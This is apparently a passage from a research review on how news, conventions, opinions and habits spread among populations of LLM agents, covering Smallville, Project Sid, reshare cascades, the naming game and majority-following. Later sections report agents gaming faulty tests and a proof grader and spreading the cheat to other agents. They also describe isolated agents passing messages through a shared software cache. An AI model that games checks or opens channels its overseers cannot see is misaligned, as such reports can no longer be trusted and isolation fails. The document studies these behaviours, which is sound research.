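Specific facts are the easiest to trace through a group of agents, because an agent that hasn't heard a fact is unlikely to guess it. Habits and opinions are harder to trace, because agents that share a model can develop the same ones without communicating. The evidence that facts spread between agents is therefore fairly good, dating back to the first well-known agent society.

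### News in Smallville

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, placed 25 agents in Smallville, a virtual village with a café, a bar, a college and a few shops. All of them ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model whose context was much too short for everything an agent had seen. Park and colleagues therefore gave each agent a memory stream, a dated list of plain English sentences recording what it did, saw and heard. Suppose Sam tells Tom that he is running for mayor. The news can travel onwards like this:

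1. The conversation enters Tom's memory stream, and the model rates its importance from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room scores 2, while asking a crush on a date scores 8.
2. When Tom later meets John, the harness scores all of Tom's memories by adding up their recency, importance and relevance to the situation, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. The highest-scoring memories that fit go into the context, and the model writes Tom's next line. If Sam's candidacy is among them, Tom may bring it up.
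4. John's memory stream records the conversation, and John can now tell someone else.

Forgetting is slow in this design. A memory's recency score falls by half a per cent for each hour of game time since the harness last retrieved it, so an invitation that has not been retrieved for a day keeps about 89 per cent of its original score before scaling. Agents also reflect two or three times a day. The harness prompts the model to list questions raised by an agent's 100 latest memories and then to draw conclusions, which it stores as new memories. Park and colleagues added reflection to help agents generalise, but it can also add a piece of news to the memory stream a second time.

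The researchers planted two pieces of news. Isabella, who runs the café, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party there, and Sam started out intending to run for mayor. The researchers also gave one agent, Maria, a crush on another, Klaus. They did not script any invitations, and Maria asked Klaus to the party without further prompting. But they did write the villagers' relationships, and so supplied part of the route by which news of the election spread. John's description, for instance, says that he and Tom are friends who "like to discuss local politics together".

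After two days of game time, Park and colleagues interviewed every agent. The number who knew about Sam's candidacy had risen from one to eight, and the number who knew about the party from one to thirteen. Because an agent may say it knows about something when it doesn't, they also checked the memory stream of each agent that claimed to know, looking for the conversation in which it had learned the news. They found one in every case. This makes Smallville good evidence of transmission, even though it had no control group.

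Isabella's party invitation reached twelve agents, and five of them came. Three of the others said they were busy, and four had expressed interest but made no plan to attend.

All these counts come from a single run, so they can't be used to tell how much the spread would vary from run to run or which parts of the memory design mattered. Park and colleagues switched off reflection and other components, but only when interviewing agents that had already completed the two-day simulation. Nobody reran the village without reflection to see how far the news would spread.

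### A planted religion in Project Sid

A year later, the company Altera tried something similar with many more agents in the video game Minecraft (Ahn, Becker, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Project Sid*). One simulation ran 500 agents for two and a half hours; runs with over 1,000 overloaded the game server. About 200 of the 500 agents began in six towns and the rest in the countryside between them. Twenty agents in the town of Meadowbrook were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion invented by people, whose deity is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their instructions gave them a strong wish to convert others.

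Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "Pasta" or "Spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled. These words would rarely come up otherwise in Minecraft, so they probably spread from the priests. However, using them does not show that an agent believed in the religion. An agent that told a priest it had no interest in Pastafarianism would count as a direct convert. An agent's status could also rise but never fall, so the total number of converts could not have dropped even if they had all lost interest. Some converts did keep using the words often, which is better evidence that they retained something.

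The simulation also produced what Ahn and colleagues call memes, such as environmentalism in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. The evidence for transmission is much weaker here. In the results, they describe a language model extracting memes from conversations, but in the methods it summarises the agents' goals into keywords and then searches each agent's goals for them. Two agents can both have "dance" among their goals without having discussed it. Rural agents produced fewer memes per head than townspeople, which Ahn and colleagues take as a sign that memes need a certain density of contact. But agents with fewer neighbours probably also talk less, and would then mention fewer topics even if nobody copied anything. The towns' names may also have influenced the memes, since every agent knew them and a name like "Woodhaven" may be enough to make a model write about trees.

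A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it had controls and four runs per condition. Twenty-five agents lived under a law that set a tax of 20 per cent of their possessions, and three others campaigned either for or against taxation. The taxpayers gave feedback on the law, a separate agent turned the feedback into amendments, and the taxpayers voted on them. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new law cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. When Ahn and colleagues kept the law fixed, payments did not change despite the campaign. The campaigners had changed what other agents said and how they voted, but this affected payments only through the amended law, which the system sent to everyone.

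### Forecasting a cascade

Whether a message spreads depends on both the network and the message, and one run of one village cannot separate their effects. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) takes advantage of the fact that a researcher can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times, which is nearly impossible with people.

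Baumann and Starnini's agents ran on a small open-weight model from Mistral. The prompt told each agent to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and stated that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post. The agent then answered yes or no to whether it would reshare the post. They asked 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*, and called the proportion of yes answers *f*(*m*, *k*). Covering every combination up to 155 contacts took about two million queries for each of four posts. Because the post stays the same while *m* changes, these measurements also test directly for social influence. The agents almost never shared a post that only a small fraction of their contacts had shared, and nearly always shared one that all their contacts had shared.

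These numbers can be used to predict how a post will spread. If every agent in a very large network has exactly three contacts, and one agent shares "Everybody should have the right to own a gun," each of its contacts sees that one account in three has shared the post. For this post *f*(1, 3) is 0.82, so on average 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 of them share it too. Each new sharer has two contacts who have not seen the post, so the next round averages 2.46 × 2 × 0.82, or about 4 sharers, and the one after that between 6 and 7. For "Migration must be limited", *f*(1, 3) is only 0.20, so the rounds average 0.6, 0.24 and 0.096 sharers, and the post soon stops spreading.

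| Post | Measured *f*(1, 3) | New sharers per sharer, 2 × *f*(1, 3) | Average number of further sharers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 0.82 | 1.64 | Keeps growing |
| Defund the police | 0.23 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Limit migration | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Stop migration | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In this network a post can take off from one sharer only if *f*(1, 3) is above one half. The calculation leaves out second chances, which matter once sharers are common. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, an agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more of its contacts shares. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.20 when one contact has shared and, to invent a figure, 0.70 when two have. The chance that it declines both times is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, so by then it has shared with probability 0.76. In general, the probability that an agent has shared by the time *m*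 contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

For networks where agents differ in how many contacts they have, the theory looks for *x*, the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. If a fraction *ρ* of agents share at the start, then

x = ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ wₖ A(k, x),

where *wₖ* is the chance that the link leads to an agent with *k* contacts, and *A*(*k*, *x*) is the chance that such an agent shares when each of its other contacts has shared with probability *x*. One starts from *x* = 0, works out the right-hand side, puts the answer back in, and repeats until *x* stops changing. The final number of sharers follows from that value. Sometimes a slight increase in *ρ* makes a low solution disappear, and the forecast jumps from a few sharers to most of the network. This is the tipping point.

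Baumann and Starnini compared these forecasts with full simulations of 1,000 agents. They used two random networks, with averages of two and five contacts per agent, and a third in which a few hubs had very many contacts. The forecasts closely matched the simulations on all three networks, including the tipping points. On the sparsest network, the gun post jumped to about 73 per cent of the agents once 1.6 per cent had shared it at the start, while the reach of the other three posts grew gradually with the number of initial sharers. The clearest discrepancy was that the post on defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted.

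The forecasts failed when they left out how many contacts an agent had. Agents shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when they saw 2 of their 10 contacts share it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when they saw 20 of 100 share it. On the network with hubs, a forecast that averaged over these differences predicted that a post would reach most agents if 1 per cent or fewer shared it at the start, whereas the forecast that used the number of contacts put this starting share at between 4 and 13 per cent. Forecasts were usually even worse when they used responses measured in one large group where everyone sees everyone, as some earlier work on majority-following did. No standard correction can fix the averaged forecasts, because they predicted too much spread on the network with hubs but too little for the gun post on the sparsest network.

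The success is less surprising given that these agents remember nothing and see only the post and two numbers, so a complete table of *f* describes everything they can do, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Tom in Smallville, by contrast, also knew who had told him about the election and what he thought of Sam. A forecast for agents like Tom would need a separate response for each kind of history, and there would quickly be too many to measure. The theory is also less accurate when an agent's contacts are connected to each other, as friends usually are.

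### Choosing to share

In these cascades, researchers prompt each agent to say whether it wants to share. In the message board experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, the agents decided for themselves whether to post. They worked on hidden functions in groups of five. The researchers varied how many inputs an agent could test per function (4, 8, 16 or 32) and how many of its eight functions the others also had (none, four or all).

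With eight tests and complete overlap, the 13 models posted very different numbers of messages. Groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 per run, and those running GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Argon 4 about 28 each. Groups running Anthropic's Fable 5.1 posted about 5, and those running three other Anthropic models posted none. Only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much from the board. Their average scores rose by 0.31, 0.11 and 0.10, respectively. The isolated groups worked on the same functions with the same number of tests, so the board must account for these gains.

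An agent can post a message without any other agent learning from it. Most Fable agents checked the board while it was empty, solved the problems alone and posted a summary at the end. With complete overlap and 16 or more tests, no Fable agent read another's message. Sol and Astra agents pooled their observations, though often late. In one Astra run, the agents began sharing results when they had used seven of their eight tests. Argon agents in a matching run asked one another to "please HOLD your queries", waited for the first results, and then divided up the remaining tests. This may be why Argon gained most, but that explanation is based on reading a few runs.

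Theories of human social learning predict that people turn to others when learning alone is difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Fable did post more when they had fewer tests, but Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 tests and relatively little with 4, when they arguably needed help most. In their messages, agents with 4 tests tended to ask for general advice and seldom discovered that they were working on the same functions, which may explain why they posted less. With 32 tests, some agents decided that they had enough data of their own.

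The effect of overlap was closer to the prediction. In Sol groups with 16 tests, agents that shared all their functions and agents that shared none posted about equally often before reading anyone else's message (3.6 and 3.4 posts per run). After reading one, they posted 31.8 times per run with complete overlap and 7.7 times with no overlap. Overlap could only have this effect if agents noticed from the messages that their problems matched. Of the four models that posted regularly in this part of the study, only Astra showed a statistically clear overall effect of overlap.

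Eichhorn and colleagues also tested agents without any messaging tools. They had in mind an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating, and that were supposed to be isolated from one another, found that they could leave messages as directory names in a shared software cache. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. In the experiment, five agents had access to a shared folder that their instructions did not mention. It contained a note from a fictitious "Agent 006" asking to exchange data. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests. OpenAI's smallest model in the study, GPT-6 Luna, never replied, although 149 of its 150 agents found the note. Some Fable agents dismissed the note as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

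The agents had been instructed to explore their whole workspace, so they did not find the note entirely on their own initiative. The result with the empty folder is more informative about diffusion. These models could keep an exchange going through ordinary files, but in this setting someone else had to start it.

### A year of Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every user is an LLM agent. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts and interactions by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents start with a backstory, a prompt that gives them a personality. They remember their past actions and can post, search, reply, follow and unfollow. Unlike the experiments, this data could in principle show agents influencing one another over months.

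Researchers who study human networks have long struggled to separate influence from homophily, the tendency to choose friends who are already like oneself, because both make friends resemble each other. Hashemi and Macy represented the meaning of each agent's posts as a vector, compared the vectors, and found strong homophily. At the moment of following, agents were 1.91 times more likely to choose a similar agent. The site's tools may contribute to this, since an agent that searches for posts about cats will mostly find agents that post about cats.

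Hashemi and Macy looked for influence by following connected agents over time. The similarity between these agents grew about sixfold in a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory written by their owners, so backstories cannot fully explain the increase. Agents' posts also drifted away from their own backstories. Hashemi and Macy consider these findings consistent with social influence.

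It is also consistent with other explanations. All agents on the site may have been growing more alike, whether or not they followed one another, because they saw the same trending posts or because the underlying models changed. If similarity rose from 0.1 to 0.6 among connected agents and from 0.1 to 0.55 among unconnected ones (invented figures), following would explain very little of the increase. Comparing connected agents with unconnected agents that started out equally similar would help settle this. The paper also reports that the agents' posts became easier for software to recognise as machine-written over the year, which makes a general drift plausible.

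Unfollowing causes a different problem. If agents tend to drop accounts that no longer interest them, the connections that last a year will be between similar agents, even if no agent has changed.

Hashemi and Macy also tried to predict agents' opinions. A model given only an agent's backstory scored 80.1 out of 100 at predicting whether the agent's posts were favourable to humans, and adding its neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 83.3. For political leaning, the score rose from 64.2 to 69.2. But information about neighbours would improve the predictions even if homophily were the only cause, because an agent's choice of whom to follow is evidence of its own views.

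The Chirper.ai data shows that agents seek out similar agents, but not how much they also influence each other. Hashemi and Macy call the study descriptive rather than causal. The company that runs such a site could measure influence by adding randomly chosen accounts to some agents' feeds and checking whether those agents' posts become more like what they read. Moltbook raises the same problem, and the owners there could intervene more directly.

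### When information spreads

For information to spread, an agent must first encounter it, and having a channel does not guarantee that. The Fable agents that never read one another's posts had a working message board. Smallville's memory design made it likely that news would return to an agent's context when the agent could pass it on, but none of these studies varied how long agents remember and then measured how far news travelled.

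Agents must also have a reason to pass the information on. The reason can come from the prompt, as it did for Isabella and the Pastafarian priests, or from what agents learn about one another, as when Sol agents discovered that they were working on the same functions. Where agents respond to what their contacts do, how far a message spreads depends on both its content and the number of contacts.

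The choice of model can outweigh all of these. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, found this with emotions instead of news. In a simulated crowd, each agent saw and heard its neighbours, and about every three seconds a language model updated its emotional state and chose its expression and movements. Although no rule transferred emotions between agents, alarm planted in a few of them spread outwards like a wave, and part of the crowd stayed alarmed. But the four models Durupinar tested differed in how strongly an agent's assigned personality affected its reactions, and this influenced whether the alarm spread at all. A forecast based on one model may therefore be wrong for the same crowd on another model, and perhaps even on the same model after its developer updates it.

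## Do agents copy one another in controlled groups?

In a controlled group, the experimenter decides what each agent reads, so habits and opinions are almost as easy to trace as news. Agents in these groups do copy one another, often very readily. But the language model they share often determines which option wins, and their instructions sometimes give them a reason to copy.

### The naming game

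The naming game is a standard model of how a population can settle on a word without a leader. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, had LLM agents play it in groups of 24:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent reads the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points.
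3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing what the other is picking.
4. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The result enters both agents' records, pushing out the oldest entry if there are already five, and the program picks a new pair.

The prompt describes a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentions a population. An agent therefore has a reason to match its partner but not to bring the whole group into agreement.

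Most early meetings fail because two random choices from ten letters match only about one time in ten. Several letters compete for a while before one takes over. Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had settled on a single letter by the fifteenth population round (one round is as many meetings as there are agents). Llama 2 groups took longer. Groups of 200 and groups that chose from the whole alphabet also reached agreement.

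The individual moves are better evidence of copying than the final agreement. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter after its first meeting 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched its partner, and switched to the partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time if it hadn't. These agents differed only in the record they had read, so the partner's choice caused the switch. But the points gave them a good reason to switch, so we can't tell from this game whether they would copy without one.

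### Why the same names keep winning

Across many groups, some letters won far more often than the equal share expected if every letter were equally good. With the full alphabet, the winner was "A" because single agents already preferred it.

Stranger still, nearly all the Llama groups settled on M over Q, although single agents showed no clear preference between them. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Out of 10,000 Llama 3.1 agents with empty records, 5,079 chose M and 4,921 chose Q, a split that could easily be chance, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. All 40 Llama 3 groups and 36 of 40 Llama 2 groups did the same. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M 26 times out of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

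The bias appears by an agent's third meeting. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, next chooses M 84.8 per cent of the time. If the letters in that record are swapped, the agent next chooses Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. These figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. The preference is therefore in the model, but it shows only in responses to certain histories, which arise only through play with other agents. Testing an agent alone with an empty record, the obvious way to measure a model's default, would miss the preference.

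Flint, Aiello and colleagues later studied much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). They used four models, including GPT-4o, and pairs of socially loaded words. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. The researchers obtained each model's probability of choosing either word for every record, then used this table of probabilities to simulate groups without calling the model again.

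In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference of single agents, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where there was none. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across the four models, but Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

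Larger groups were more predictable. Among GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", the share that settled on "African" rose with group size from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and finally 100. In a small group, chance early choices can fill most agents' records with one word before the model's slight preference has much effect, but in a large group they average out. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

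For very large groups the outcome follows from an equation. Let *xₖ* be the share of agents whose record has form *k*, and *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) the probability that an agent with record *i* ends up with record *k* after meeting an agent with record *j*. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term counts agents leaving form *k*, and the sum counts agents arriving at it. Every *P* comes from the model's table of choices, so anyone who has the table can calculate the winning word in advance.

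Large groups in the naming game can settle on the same name every time, even when isolated agents have no preference. The agents copy one another, and the model they share determines which name they settle on. This complicates the sceptic's test of restarting a group many times, because getting the same result each time doesn't rule out copying.

### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also started groups with every record full of one letter, then added committed agents that always used the losing letter. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could convert the rest.

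| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

Similar experiments with people put the threshold at about 25 per cent. In these agent populations it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent among 48) to 67 per cent, a majority. Committed groups below the threshold left the population using both letters. These thresholds are rough because they rest on three runs for Llama 3 and ten for each of the other models, and for most models conversion had to happen within 30 population rounds.

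These experiments are good evidence of transmission because the researchers introduced the rival letter themselves, and it then spread to agents that had seen only the other letter. The zero for Llama 3.1 is evidence against transmission, because those groups switched from Q to M even when nobody promoted M. A model's own tendencies can therefore override even a unanimous convention.

### Following the majority

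Agents also copy without any reward. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of its "friends" and the opinion each supported, "k" or "z", then asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the list didn't include their own current opinion. Groups began evenly split, and the program updated one agent at a time. The program also swapped the two labels at random to cancel some models' preference for one letter.

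If *N₊* agents support one option and *N₋* the other, let *m* = (*N₊* − *N₋*)/*N*. This is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for complete agreement. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed the curve

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. At *β* = 0, an agent ignores the others and picks at random. Neutral copying would give a straight line, *P* = ½(1 + *m*), which has the same slope at an even split as the curve with *β* = 1. When *β* is above 1, agents exaggerate small majorities, which cultural evolution theory calls conformist bias. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support "k", so *m* is 0.2. A neutral copier chooses "k" with probability 0.60, and an agent with *β* = 3 does so with probability 0.77. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and leaned slightly against small majorities.

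A majority force *β* above 1 is not enough to produce complete agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of *N* produces roughly *N*e^(−2β) dissenters each time all its agents update. That number falls below one when *β* exceeds ½ ln *N*, or about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. This threshold rises with group size, but for most models *β* falls as the group grows and the list of friends gets longer. A model's agents can therefore reach agreement in a reasonable time only up to the group size at which *β* equals the threshold. Beyond that size, the expected time grows exponentially.

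The largest group that could reach agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. Two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed to agree in any of 20 runs with 50 agents. In another simulation, 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B split into camps whenever they failed to agree, and the camps kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together.

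The models tested all date from 2023 and 2024, so their limits are weak evidence about current models. Among them, the limit rose steeply with scores on a general knowledge test. De Marzo and colleagues compare it with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group, but the comparison is loose. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only saw a stream of simple choices. An agent with no other information also has little reason to resist the majority.

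### Groups that hold an opinion their members disfavour

The obvious next step is to give agents a reason to resist. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. They let the models keep their preferences, and the curve becomes

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

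where *h* is the strength of the preference, measured on the same scale as the majority. Take an agent with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. If the group is evenly split, it chooses its preferred opinion 69 per cent of the time. If everyone else holds the opposite opinion, it chooses its preferred one only 4 per cent of the time. A group of such agents that starts on the disfavoured side will therefore stay there, with about 94 per cent holding the opinion at any time.

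The group can get stuck like this only if *β* is above 1 and *h* is weaker than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For *β* = 2 this gives 0.27, so an agent with *h* = 0.3 and the rest of its group would always return to the agent's preferred opinion.

Groups of 50 agents on Gemma 3 27B illustrate both cases. From an even split, they always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups moved back to self-identification and others didn't. When 45 started there, nearly every group stayed. With "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the same model returned to renewable energy from any starting point. Over 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the region where Gemma groups can get stuck, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5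 mini. De Marzo and colleagues then tested 20 random pairs per model, starting groups on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they recovered.

Stubborn agents can change a group's opinion. Adding 35 of them to 50 ordinary Gemma agents switched the group's opinion on gender, and the new opinion persisted after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some opinion pairs, a number equal to less than 10 per cent of the group was enough to switch the group's opinion.

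This result comes closer than the naming game to showing a tradition that outlives its founders. The ordinary agents have no memory and get a new random name at every update, so an agent being updated is in effect a newcomer. It reads a list of what the group currently thinks, and the opinion persists through that list.

"Misalignment" is a strong word, however, for a group departing from the opinion it would reach from an even split, since that opinion may not be the better one. The researchers always imposed the contrary majority, either at the start or through stubborn agents. None of these groups drifted from an even split to the disfavoured side. The agents also saw only labels, with no arguments or consequences attached.

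Agents also imitate one another when their choices have consequences. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six economic games and varied which agents could see one another's past moves. In five games, agents moved towards the choices of the peers they could see, by more than the group's general trend would explain. In the sixth, which rewarded avoiding a crowd, they moved away. Imitation wasn't always good for the group. In a game where each agent could profit from the others' contributions without contributing, groups did best when agents saw none of their peers' individual choices.

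### The spread of cheating

Agents give up nothing by adopting a letter or a one-line opinion. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents would copy something their instructions forbade. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests listed a wrong answer as correct, so correct code always failed it. The agent could submit correct code anyway, stop and report the fault, or cheat, for instance by writing code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

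When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of past submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that a submission counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did. The instructions therefore prompted the first cheating in the teams.

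When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This is the most striking contrast in the study, but it may overstate copying, because it seems to come from live team records and teammates worked on the same problem. If some problems invite cheating more than others, the agents that saw a cheat would have been more likely to cheat anyway. Planting the record removes this difficulty, because Vaid then decides which agents see a cheat.

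| Comparison | Share that cheated | Does it show transmission? |
|---|---|---|
| First round in a team, or alone | 33% and 7% | No, the record was empty |
| Accepted cheat in the team's record, or only honest work | 94% and 4% | Probably, but the problems may have differed |
| One planted accepted cheat, or none | 96% and 44% | Yes |
| Next problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat or an empty record | 70% and 32% | Yes, and the habit carried over |
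| Next problem, solved by a fresh agent with notes from one of those agents | 39% and 32% | Barely |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256, or none | 44% and 2% | Partly, because only the first cheater was planted |

The planted record raised Luna's cheating rate by 52 percentage points, compared with 90 in the live teams. One planted cheat also raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

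The comparison with a fresh agent matters most for culture. An agent that had cheated, or seen cheating, kept the habit while the episode stayed in its context. The habit also spread among agents that read the same record, but an agent's written notes passed little of it on to a fresh agent.

In the network experiment, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with none of it marked as accepted. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On one problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated on their own, so something the agents saw must have caused the rise. Seeing six honest teammates fail the test also raised the rate, from 0 to 14 per cent, so other agents' cheating wasn't the only cause. On a second problem,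 none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A planted cheat therefore doesn't always spread, and two problems are too few to tell how often it does.

Part of what the agents got from one another seems to be a working method. When a lone agent was shown a cheat as an anonymous piece of code, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and saying that the code came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, but 72 of 84 also copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

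Approval also affected copying. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. Rejection did not reliably prevent cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated.

Agents could also discourage others from cheating. When the record contained one unapproved cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

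A source's identity may matter more when agents are weighing evidence. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error*, Das and Roy (2026) found that agents answering factual and reasoning questions gave identical evidence more weight when it came from a high-status agent, particularly if the evidence was weak or wrong. People show a similar tendency, which cultural evolution researchers call prestige bias.

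### A hundred mathematics agents

Vaid planted most of the first cheats, but agents at Google DeepMind came up with one themselves. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described a group of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and working on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. According to skybrian's forum post *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, which quotes the paper, the agents had a shared knowledge base, private messages and a public message board, and the cheating began when they reached the harder open conjectures.

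One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs. Tbreak reports that fake solutions spread through the remaining problems via the shared library within 27 minutes. The instructions had forbidden cheating, but The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14 per cent of the agents cheated. About a quarter of the agents resisted without human prompting by auditing the fake proofs, messaging other agents, refusing to continue or filing complaints. Nobody was monitoring the complaints, and Vaid notes that the objectors had no tools to stop the spread.

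The researchers set out to observe collaboration, so they ran no matching group without a library. Copies of one model can find the same trick independently, much as Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name without contact. But the trick spread quickly after a single discovery, which makes copying the more likely explanation. A stronger test would check whether each cheating agent had opened the library entry before submitting its first fake proof.

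The agents responded differently to the exploit even though they all ran on the same model. Some adopted it, others campaigned against it, and at least three-fifths did neither.

### Could the models be reciting the experiments?

The models' training data probably includes much of the decades of research on coordination games and conformity. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may simply be reproducing published results. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge.

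Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code prunes an agent's options after a match, which would make convergence almost automatic. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend this as a standard part of the naming game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They add that agreement between two players does not guarantee agreement in a group, because different pairs can settle on different letters.

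The paper also argues that the agents were not simply following a strategy from their training data. When asked whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. The recommended strategy for a game with one opponent is to find a match and then stick with it. If every agent had done so rigidly, the group would have been left with several letters and no consensus. The agents reached consensus by giving up letters that had worked before when new partners used different ones.

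Neither set of questions settles what drives the agents' choices, because whether a model can describe a theory doesn't show whether it uses it. The details of the results are better evidence. Groups had consistent favourites even between options that no textbook ranks, such as M over Q, or one of two random strings in Llama 3 groups. Models that were acting out the expected outcome should also reach it every time, but large Llama 3.1 groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young".

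The objection does weaken the comparison with people. If a model switches to its partner's letter because it has read that this is how to play, the letter still passed from one agent to the other, but the rule for copying came from human writing. A similar threshold or curve in human groups is then weak evidence of a similar process.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing agents on a game that appears nowhere in the training data, though they doubt that researchers can easily invent one that is also worth studying. Vaid's programming task partly meets this standard. The training data certainly includes material on conformity, and it may include accounts of agents that cheat on tests. But agents given the same problem and the same ban on cheating behaved differently depending on what the record contained.

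## Moltbook: influence among agents and the role of their owners

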